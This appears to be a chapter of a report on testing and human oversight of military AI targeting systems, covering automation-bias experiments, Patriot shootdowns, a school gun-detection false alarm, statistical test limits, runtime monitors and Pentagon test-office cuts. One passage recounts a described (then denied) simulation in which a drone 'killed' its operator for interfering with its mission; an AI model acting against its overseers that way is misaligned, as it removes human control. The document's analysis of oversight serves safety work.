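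A fault shared by many drones does harm only when something triggers it. Drones spread along a long front see different things, so a fault triggered by an odd shadow may affect only one of them. A particular date, a software update or the first snow of winter can trigger a fault in all of them within hours, and so can an opponent who knows how. Running different software on different drones could limit the damage, but would require testing each version.

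## Does a human check catch the errors?

The usual safeguard against a faulty or deceived system is a person who must approve each engagement. This check helps only when the person is right and the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, weakens the check. So does algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

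### What a reviewer can add

Suppose a system raises 99 correct alarms and 4,000 false ones, the same proportions as in the example with one hostile track among 4,001.

| Reviewer | Correct alarms approved | False alarms approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 4,000 | 2.4% |
| Rejects 80% of false alarms and no correct ones | 99 | 800 | 11% |
| Rejects 80% of false alarms and 10% of correct ones | 89 | 800 | 10% |
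| Agrees with the machine 95% of the time, whatever the truth | 94 | 3,800 | 2.4% |

A reviewer who rejects 80% of the machine's false alarms still approves about eight or nine harmless tracks for each hostile one. A reviewer who agrees with the machine 95% of the time, regardless of whether it is right, removes 5% of the false alarms and 5% of the correct ones, so the targets this reviewer approves are no more likely to be threats than those the machine flagged.

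An army cannot tell these reviewers apart by how often they approve. If 95% of a system's alarms were correct, a perfect reviewer would also approve 95% of them.

To tell false alarms from real ones, a reviewer needs information that the machine did not use. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such information. A reviewer also needs time to examine that information and the authority to reject an alarm without being punished.

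For a human check to work, the reviewer's mistakes must also differ from the machine's. Suppose that 80 of 100 false alarms are obvious to a person, such as trees labelled as soldiers, and 20 are convincing decoys. A reviewer who rejects 95% of the trees and 20% of the decoys catches 80 of the 100. If a software upgrade then stops the machine from mistaking trees for soldiers, only the decoys remain, and the same reviewer catches 4 of the 20. The upgrade removes 80% of the machine's false alarms, but the number that get past the reviewer falls only from 20 to 16.

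### When the machine disagrees

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how far people follow advice when identifying aircraft. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries ten pictures of aircraft each, and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an answer that was right or wrong at random. They described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answers.

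In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed 23% of their answers after receiving random advice. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so if few people changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

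These rates also include people who corrected a mistake, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean better judgement. In the practice rounds, participants got 53% of the aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to a system that had supposedly passed extensive tests.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier pictures, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

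Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took part three years after the civilians and got 77% of practice answers right, compared with the civilians' 52%. A statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of such a large gap in skill.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was also wrong half the time, so the description was no guide to accuracy in this experiment. An army that wrongly told such cadets its software was well tested could make them worse reviewers.

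Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because they say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet their count of 1,592 is close to the expected number of all trials with AI advice. The 702 civilians saw five easier pictures each, about 45% of them with AI advice, which gives about 1,580 trials. The 45% rejection rate therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. If so, the 8.3% and 18.2% also understate how often people gave way when wrong advice contradicted them.

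People deferred to the machine far more often when they could not check the answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They showed each participant eight pictures, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said it could be wrong.

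| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answers, and their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points. A reviewer could therefore feel surer of a strike because a machine agreed, even when its agreement carried no information. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants deferred to a humanoid robot in 67.9% of disagreements and to a machine that displayed its advice in a text box in 65.1%.

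Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their results do not show that people trust machines more than other people. Taking a second opinion about something half remembered is also reasonable. The participants were not trained reviewers, and the researchers say they did not design the task to model real military targeting. But an analyst looking at a blurred shape on a screen may be just as unsure, and is then likely to rely on the machine when an independent opinion would be most useful.

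In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. Their comments are weak evidence about how much the advice influenced them, because people can adopt a recommendation and then come up with their own reasons for it.

### Supervising Patriot

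Patriot crews have to watch a screen for hours while almost nothing happens, which none of these experiments required. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with such systems as an engineering psychologist. He led the US Army's efforts to improve the crews' vigilance after the shootdowns of 2003.

Patriot's automatic mode took its firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. People were supposed to handle those situations, but the automatic mode gave them few chances to influence the computer's decision.

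Hawley's early studies helped persuade the Army not to use Patriot's automatic mode when it first deployed the system in 1984. After the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, the Army became complacent and began to rely on the automatic mode. In 1992 he warned the people developing the system and its training, without success.

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. Supervising a machine is a different job from operating one, and a crew that rarely has to intervene gets little practice at deciding when to.

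After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check. They left Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the battery was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a Navy F/A-18.

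This differs from CNA's account, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without scrutiny. Hawley studied the shootdowns for the Army and gives more detail, so his version is probably the better guide to the sequence of events. If it is right, the officer never decided to fire. The new check had given one command two meanings, depending on the battery's setting, which the officer had to remember under pressure.

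An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues more broadly that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents that militaries then blame on crews. In one of its cases, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, which punishing the crew would not fix.

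### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly rejected a false alarm, but armed police still came. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches video from more than 7,000 cameras for objects that look like guns. At Kenwood High School, the software flagged a 16-year-old student's crisp packet as a gun. The company blamed the lighting, the packet's colours and the way he was holding it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*.

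Trained staff in the school district's safety department are supposed to review every alert and call the police only if they confirm it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. and the cancellation one or two minutes later. But the principal did not know about the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer at 7:17. More police arrived at 7:23. The student said about eight police cars came and officers pointed guns at him, ABC 17 News reports. They searched him and found no weapon.

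The reviewers had the right information and enough time, and they made the right decision. However, the principal had received the alert by another route and had not received the cancellation. Such a gap can make review much less effective. If reviewers reject 80% of false alarms but one in ten also reaches somebody who acts without waiting for the review, 28% of false alarms lead to a response instead of 20%.

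Removing the immediate alert to the principal could delay the response when a student really has a gun. A safer design would keep that alert, but send any cancellation to everyone who received it and require them to check the alert's status before calling the police.

School officials said at the time that Omnilert had worked as intended, and about a week later the district announced retraining, according to The Baltimore Banner. The state's Inspector General for Education investigated and rejected the claim that the system had discriminated by race, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Even if the software and the reviewers both did what the district expected, the system as a whole sent armed officers to confront a boy whom its staff had cleared 17 minutes earlier.

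### Minab and the pace of checking

The US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 raised the question of whether people can check targets properly when software lets them act so quickly. By late March, nobody had publicly established whether AI played any role in selecting the school. Hehir, who supports binding rules on autonomous weapons, acknowledges that most of the blame has fallen on human error, but sees the strike as a warning about acting quickly on faulty intelligence. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

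Hehir reports that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war. At 1,000 targets a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. Spending half an hour on each target would take 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large military could assign that many people, so a hurried review at this pace would partly be a staffing decision.

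Software also reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those staff probably didn't check targets, but some would have handled the information behind each strike and had a chance to question it.

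If the target record was outdated, as the preliminary findings suggest, a reviewer could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike on the school. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look for newer evidence. One officer described a 20-second review for Lavender, which would leave no time for that, but Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect.

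### Ways to improve the check

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. This keeps the answer from shaping their first look at the evidence, and makes it possible to count how often they disagreed with it. But participants in both the aircraft experiments and the drone simulations judged first, and many still changed their minds after seeing the machine's answer. None of the experiments included a group that saw the machine's answer first, so we can't tell from them whether judging first helped. Under a stricter rule, reviewers wouldn't be asked to reconsider, and any disagreement would stop the engagement or send the evidence to another person who had seen neither the reviewer's answer nor the machine's. This would cause more delays and more missed threats.

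Supervisors can also mix planted test cases with the real ones. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. If a reviewer rejects 80 of 100 planted false alarms, their true rejection rate for false alarms is probably between 71% and 87%. Planted threats would show how often the same reviewer rejects correct alarms. Supervisors could use the two rates to identify a reviewer who simply agrees with the machine, which they cannot do from a count of approvals.

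Indirect evidence suggests that planted cases could also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An occasional planted mistake might therefore remind reviewers that the system can fail, but this finding is not a direct test of planted cases. The planted cases would need to resemble the machine's real mistakes, since a reviewer who rejects a tree labelled as a soldier may still fail to recognise a decoy. They would also have to stay disconnected from the weapons, because a test scenario in NORAD's live computers caused the false alarm of November 1979.

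The evidence for minimum review times is weaker. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so time alone may not explain the difference. In the drone simulations, participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked. Most still deferred to the robot when its answer differed from theirs, because the symbol was missing from the picture however long they looked. An enforced wait is also impossible when a missile will arrive in less than a minute.

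Requiring reviewers to consult a source that the machine did not use may be a better use of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations of the machine's answer can discourage such checking if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The review covers work with AI in general, so weapons crews might respond differently. For a fixed target such as a building, the software could block approval until the reviewer had entered the date of the latest satellite image and what it showed.

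## Can reliability be shown before the system is used?

Human reviewers miss some of a machine's errors, so an army needs to know how often the machine errs before relying on it. Engineers can measure how often fairly common errors occur by testing the system many times and counting its mistakes. As errors get rarer, the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical, and engineers have to add other kinds of evidence.

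### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system has an unknown chance p of engaging a harmless aircraft. Testers fly n harmless aircraft past it, and it engages none of them. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

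(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 clean trials, and more if the system makes any mistakes:

| Errors in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
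|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

A test range that flew 20 aircraft past the system on 250 days a year would take six years to complete 30,000 trials. A system that errs once in 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of passing, because a single mistake means failure. Even a system that errs at a tenth of the permitted rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

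The rule of three works only if the trials are representative of the conditions of use. Testers of an air-defence system could save time by playing back radar recordings of ordinary air traffic, but most airliners have working transponders. Suppose 5% of the friendly aircraft in a war have a broken transponder, and the system engages 1% of those. Its false engagement rate will be at least 5 in 10,000, five times the limit, even if it made no errors in a test where every transponder worked. Conformal guarantees fail for the same reason when conditions change.

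The trials also have to be independent. If a fault depends on the weather or the viewing angle, 30,000 video frames from ten flights may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, doubts that testers can meet these conditions for complex autonomous systems. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that nobody is likely to know the mix of situations such a system will encounter, even without an opponent trying to deceive it. There are also too many possible combinations of inputs, stored information, missions and actions to sample properly. They make an exception for simple devices such as anti-lock brakes, which compare an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold.

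### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation sets a far stricter limit for some software. A software failure that could destroy an airliner must be rarer than about once in a billion flying hours. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical test could show that software meets this limit. By the rule of three, the test would need three billion hours without a failure. With 1,000 copies running day and night, it would take about 340 years.

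They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a billion hours. Testers could measure the individual rates within months. But the combined rate is valid only if the failures are independent, and confirming that by testing would take about as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

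A weapon allowed one false engagement per 10,000 encounters can be far less reliable than an airliner. But encounters add up quickly. Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 30 days over Iraq. To show that a weapon makes fewer than one false engagement per million observations, an army would need about three million trials without a false engagement.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a long period without failures should expect only about a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. Even 30,000 clean encounters would give only about a 50% chance of another 30,000. An army that plans to use a weapon far more than it has tested it therefore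 needs some other reason for confidence.

### What earlier evidence is worth

Testers usually have some evidence before trials begin. They may have tested an earlier version in similar conditions, or analysed the design and found few ways for it to fail. They can use Bayes' theorem to combine this evidence with the results of new trials, which reduces the number of trials needed.

For example, suppose earlier evidence justifies a 90% probability that a design is sound, erring once in 100,000 encounters, and a 10% probability that it has a flaw that makes it err once in 1,000. About 750 trials without an error would then raise the probability that it is sound to 95%.

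This reduction in testing depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If the flaw would cause only one error in 5,000 encounters, testers need about 3,900 trials, because a rarer error is harder to catch. If instead the starting probability should have been 50% rather than 90%, 750 trials without an error raise it only to 68%. Littlewood and Strigini's objection also applies here. An engineer can justify a claim of extreme reliability after a short test only if they were already nearly convinced of it and had good reason to be.

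### Simulation

A computer can run 30,000 simulated encounters overnight without endangering anyone. It can also simulate situations that no test range could safely stage, such as 200 missiles approaching while an airliner crosses the area. But a system that makes no mistakes in simulation could still make them in real use if the simulation is inaccurate, so engineers have to check how closely it matches real conditions.

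Testers can put an upper limit on a system's real error rate by recreating live trials in a simulator and comparing the system's decisions in the two. Whenever the system errs in a live trial, either it also errs in the simulated version or the two decisions differ. The real error rate therefore cannot exceed the simulated error rate plus the rate at which the decisions differ.

Suppose a system completes 30,000 simulated encounters without an error, which puts its simulated error rate below 0.01%. Engineers also recreate 200 live flights in simulation, and the system's decisions match those made in flight every time. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate of disagreement is below 1.5%, so the real error rate could be as high as about 1.51%. If the 200 live flights were themselves free of errors, they would have put the limit at 1.5% without any simulation.

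Simulation can support a stronger claim only if there are other reasons to trust the simulator. Physicists understand radar echoes and the motion of aircraft well, and engineers can check a model of each separately. Nobody has a comparable theory of how frightened drivers behave at a checkpoint. Simulated results may therefore be good evidence about whether a gun can track a missile but poor evidence about whether a system can judge intent.

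Sparrow and colleagues still consider simulation essential, but want it to explore the limits of a system's decisions as well as physical limits such as speed and range. In December 2025, GAO recommended that Pentagon policies for weapons in general require repeated rounds of testing with digital twins, computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

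### Looking for failures on purpose

Testers can find rare failures sooner with a guided search than by testing random situations. A search program might start with a simulated airliner that the system correctly ignores, then change its altitude, speed and transponder signal a little at a time in whichever direction raises the threat estimate. If one situation in 100,000 causes a false engagement, random testing will need 100,000 attempts on average to find one, but a guided search may need only a few hundred.

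Engineers can fix a failure found this way, but they can't work out an error rate from these searches alone, because the searches deliberately concentrate on difficult cases. Testers also need to know how common those cases are in use. Suppose they simulate 10,000 friendly jets with dead transponders and the system engages 50, or 0.5%. If one friendly jet in 500 has a dead transponder, these errors add 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate at which the system engages friendly jets. If a faulty batch of equipment raises the share to one in five, they add 1 in 1,000.

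A search that finds no faults is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Testers can check the search by planting known faults in a copy of the software and counting how many are found, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

People also have to be willing to report what they find. In 2023, a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that "killed" its operator for interfering with its mission. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel said he had meant a thought experiment. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that a real simulation with that result would have been a reason to fix the drone, not to abandon the project. Wood warns that if developers expect punishment for every failure, they will make just as many errors but reveal fewer of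 them. This is a good argument for rewarding testers who find faults, but it does not settle how many faults should lead an army to cancel a project. Wood accepts that some projects will have too many to continue.

### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including ones that nobody would think to test. The best-known example of such proofs for neural networks involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers replaced a very large table of recommendations with 45 small networks. Each network takes five measurements: the distance to another aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

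Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a program called Reluplex to check these networks. For example, they checked the rule that a network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, approaching and within a certain range of distances. Each network contains 300 internal units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Once the program has fixed which units are at zero, the network becomes a linear function, and algebra can determine whether any input in the range breaks the rule.

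Each of the 300 units can be active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting the problem into cases only when necessary. It proved some of the properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on a few.

A network that recognises people in camera images is much harder to check, partly because it may have millions of inputs instead of five. Faster computers and better methods may reduce that problem, but they would not help anyone write the rule to be proved. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a range of angles and speeds, but no range of pixel values corresponds to "civilian". In law, whether someone is a civilian protected from attack depends on which group they belong to and what they are doing, so a farmer and a fighter can look identical in a photograph.

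Developers could define a civilian as anyone whom analysts label as one, but that gives them only a finite set of examples, which includes the analysts' mistakes. Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that no small change in brightness will alter the system's label for a particular picture. This protects against some kinds of deception, but if the original label is wrong, the proof guarantees only that the system will give the same wrong label when the brightness changes slightly.

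A proof also applies only to the mathematical model the engineers analysed. Many proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. Rounding caused the Patriot clock at Dhahran to lose a third of a second.

### Limits during use

A formal rule for where and when a weapon may fire is much easier to write. A simple separate program, called a runtime monitor, can block every engagement outside a set area, after a set time or against anything but a set type of target. Wood notes that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires limits of time, place and operation for autonomous weapons. Rules about time and place involve only a few measurements, so engineers can test or even prove that the monitor follows them.

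These limits reduce the harm from errors without making the recogniser more accurate. The expected number of false engagements is the number of harmless objects the weapon encounters multiplied by its error rate for each one. If a drone mistakes one in 1,000 harmless objects for a target and encounters 200 an hour, it will make 0.4 false engagements on average in a two-hour flight and 0.05 in a 15-minute flight. A drone with one warhead can make at most one false engagement, even if its error rate is far higher than estimated.

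A limit can fail if the information it relies on is wrong. For example, jamming or false satellite signals can make a drone miscalculate its position and fire outside its permitted area.

A limit on target type can also make a system miss threats. Suppose a monitor on USS Vincennes had blocked any shot at a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian transponder code. The Aegis system had recorded that Iran Air Flight 655 was doing both, so the monitor would have saved the airliner. But an attacker who knew the rule could climb and send a civilian code to prevent the ship from firing.

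### Silent trials

Before an army lets a system act, it can run the system beside its human crews with the weapon disconnected. The software receives live sensor data and records what it would have done. This tests it on real weather, equipment faults and traffic without letting its mistakes kill anyone.

Two years after Sparrow's paper, the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed something similar in *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), which compares autonomous systems to junior doctors in training. An army would first certify a system's least risky function and use it under supervision. Meanwhile, the system would record what it would have done if allowed to perform riskier functions, and the army would allow these one at a time if the record was good. Porter and colleagues also want systems to have built-in equipment for storing and sharing this data, so that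 exercises and real missions provide evidence.

If a silent system had watched all 41,000 coalition sorties over Iraq in 2003 and never recommended firing at one, the rule of three would have put its false engagement rate below about 1 in 14,000 under those conditions. That is a lot of evidence for 30 days, but showing a rate below 1 in 41,000 would take about three times as many sorties without a false recommendation.

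Investigators also have to find out which recommendations were right. An air force knows which aircraft were its own, so investigators can check those cases against flight records. They can rarely do the same for a person on the ground. Treating the crew's decision as the correct answer would count every disagreement against the machine, even when the crew was wrong, and would hide every mistake they shared.

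Silent trials in peacetime contain few or no real attacks, so they provide little evidence about how often the system misses threats. They also can't show how people would react to a live system. Pilots might fly differently near an autonomous weapon, and a crew might stop checking the radar once the system could fire by itself.

### Safety arguments

None of these methods is sufficient alone, so engineers combine them in a safety argument, or assurance case. This document states a claim, such as "the system will engage fewer than one friendly jet in 50,000", divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. Sparrow and colleagues recommend this approach for autonomous systems. They point out that the military already fields explosives based on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or even one in ten million, which nobody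 could show by testing. The comparison is only partly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, no theory predicts which problems will be easy or hard for many autonomous systems.

Splitting a reliability claim into parts seems to save a lot of testing. Suppose the recogniser mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 friendly jets for threats, a monitor fails to block fewer than 1 in 50 of those mistakes, and an operator approves fewer than 1 in 10 of those that remain. Multiplying the three limits gives 1 in 50,000. By the rule of three, testing the parts separately takes 300, 150 and 30 trials without a failure, or 480 in all, compared with 150,000 for testing the combined claim directly.

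But the monitor's 150 trials must be cases that the recogniser got wrong, and the operator's 30 must be cases that got past both the recogniser and the monitor. If such cases are as rare as claimed, collecting 30 of them from ordinary flights takes 30 × 50 × 100 = 150,000 flights, which is the number the argument was meant to avoid.

Testers can create difficult cases, but they then have to assume that these resemble real ones. If they instead test the three parts on unrelated cases, they have to assume that the parts fail independently. If a dead transponder made all three parts fail and occurred on one flight in 1,000, the true failure rate would be at least 50 times the calculated one.

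People who write a safety argument can also find it more convincing than they should. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recent safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. To be useful, a safety argument needs a reader with the time, expertise and independence to challenge it.

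### When the software changes

All this evidence applies to only one version of a system. Retraining a neural network usually changes internal values throughout the network, so a version that is better at recognising snow-covered tanks may also start to mistake tractors for tanks. Even a small change to a threshold or a prompt can alter which cases reach a human reviewer.

Rerunning the old tests catches some of these problems, but it cannot restore the old level of confidence on its own. Suppose a system makes three errors in 30,000 trials, its developers correct them, and the new version passes the same 30,000 trials. The rule of three does not apply to that result, because the developers changed the software to fit those cases. They need cases they have not used during development.

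After an update, testers can reuse some of the evidence about the old version by comparing its decisions with the new version's. If the old version errs less than once in 10,000 encounters, and the new version makes the same decisions on 30,000 fresh and representative recordings, the new version's error rate is below about 2 in 10,000. Nobody has to label the recordings, because testers only check whether the decisions match. The method works for minor repairs, but an update meant to change many decisions needs a new test of those decisions.

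A live test of 30,000 encounters could take years, which is a serious problem for military software that changes every few weeks. The problem is worse for systems that keep learning during use. Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting such a system learn but not letting it act on what it has learned until people have examined it.

An army also needs to know which version it tested. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on guidance that took effect in September 2026. Programmers who use AI to write military software must record the models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test it, and a person must approve every AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Those records would help investigators match evidence to a version, but the guidance covers how people write code and does not set an error rate for weapons.

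### How US testers propose to examine a decision

The two Institute for Defense Analyses papers argue that testers need to observe a system's internal workings as well as count its successes. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and choice of action. If a system fails to warn its operator about a threat, the radar may have missed it, the software may have misclassified it or decided no warning was needed, or the operator may have overlooked the warning. A test that records only the final result cannot distinguish these failures, and each one needs a different repair.

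The paper illustrates the use of such a diagnosis with a Doppler radar, which detects objects by their motion. The radar should easily distinguish a fast vehicle from the stationary ground, so if it fails, engineers can probably fix the fault. A slow vehicle is harder to distinguish from trees moving in the wind, and raising the detection threshold removes false alarms but also makes the radar miss some vehicles. A parked vehicle may be impossible to distinguish from certain backgrounds with that sensor, however good the software is. Testers who know which of these problems they face can tell an army whether to wait for a repair, choose a threshold or buy a different sensor.

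Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish between false and incomplete information about the world. A Patriot computer that listed a Tornado jet as a missile had false information. If a system correctly located every vehicle in a city but had no information about an evacuation order, its information would be incomplete, and improving its object recognition would not help.

Manufacturers can make this kind of testing impossible by claiming trade secrets. Porter and colleagues report that such claims had already kept military testers from seeing how several systems worked, and they recommend that the Pentagon secure rights to the decision software and its data. They also recommend measuring how quickly an opponent can find a way to deceive a system and how quickly its owner can respond, because a fixed list of deception tests soon goes out of date.

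Testers first have to know which programmes contain AI. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes that used AI to identify themselves, none did, although the center had counted several hundred. Porter and colleagues suspect that budgets or politics may have been part of the reason.

Some of these ideas have since reached official plans. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for a common system to evaluate AI models. The system should compare the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It should also simulate communications failures and automatically attack the models (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). The comparison, which is missing from the published figures on Maven, would help show whether a human reviewer improves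 the result.

The same month, a US task force adopted common test guidelines for weapons that defend against small drones. Smith (2026), in *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech*, reports that every evaluation must now collect the same core performance data, which should make results from different organisations easier to compare. If those data include false alarms per hour as well as drones destroyed, armies could learn something about the danger to friendly aircraft.

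### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

Good test methods need people to apply them. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress established in 1983, is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, arguing that many of its functions were redundant and slowed weapons delivery.

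The order reduced the office from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Counts of the earlier staff differ, and the posts that GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists by area add up to 89. By January 2026 the number had risen from 30 to 45. The armed services still have their own test teams, but the cuts weakened the check on those teams by people who do not work for the service that wants the weapon.

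According to GAO, the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of the drop came from programmes that had finished testing or that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged, rather than from the staff cuts. But the remaining staff told GAO they had more programmes to assess, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They identified a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

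New weapons increasingly reach troops through a faster process called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff worried that the services could use the process to avoid legally required tests. GAO warned of a higher risk that weapons will arrive with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any that had. Its figures cover weapons of every kind, so they do not show how many autonomous systems lost independent oversight.

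Hegseth defended the faster approach in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delay can kill soldiers if they have to face drones without a defence that already exists. His argument is strongest for a weapon whose mistakes only waste ammunition. It is much weaker for one that may kill civilians or friendly pilots, because a hidden fault in that weapon is itself an operational risk.

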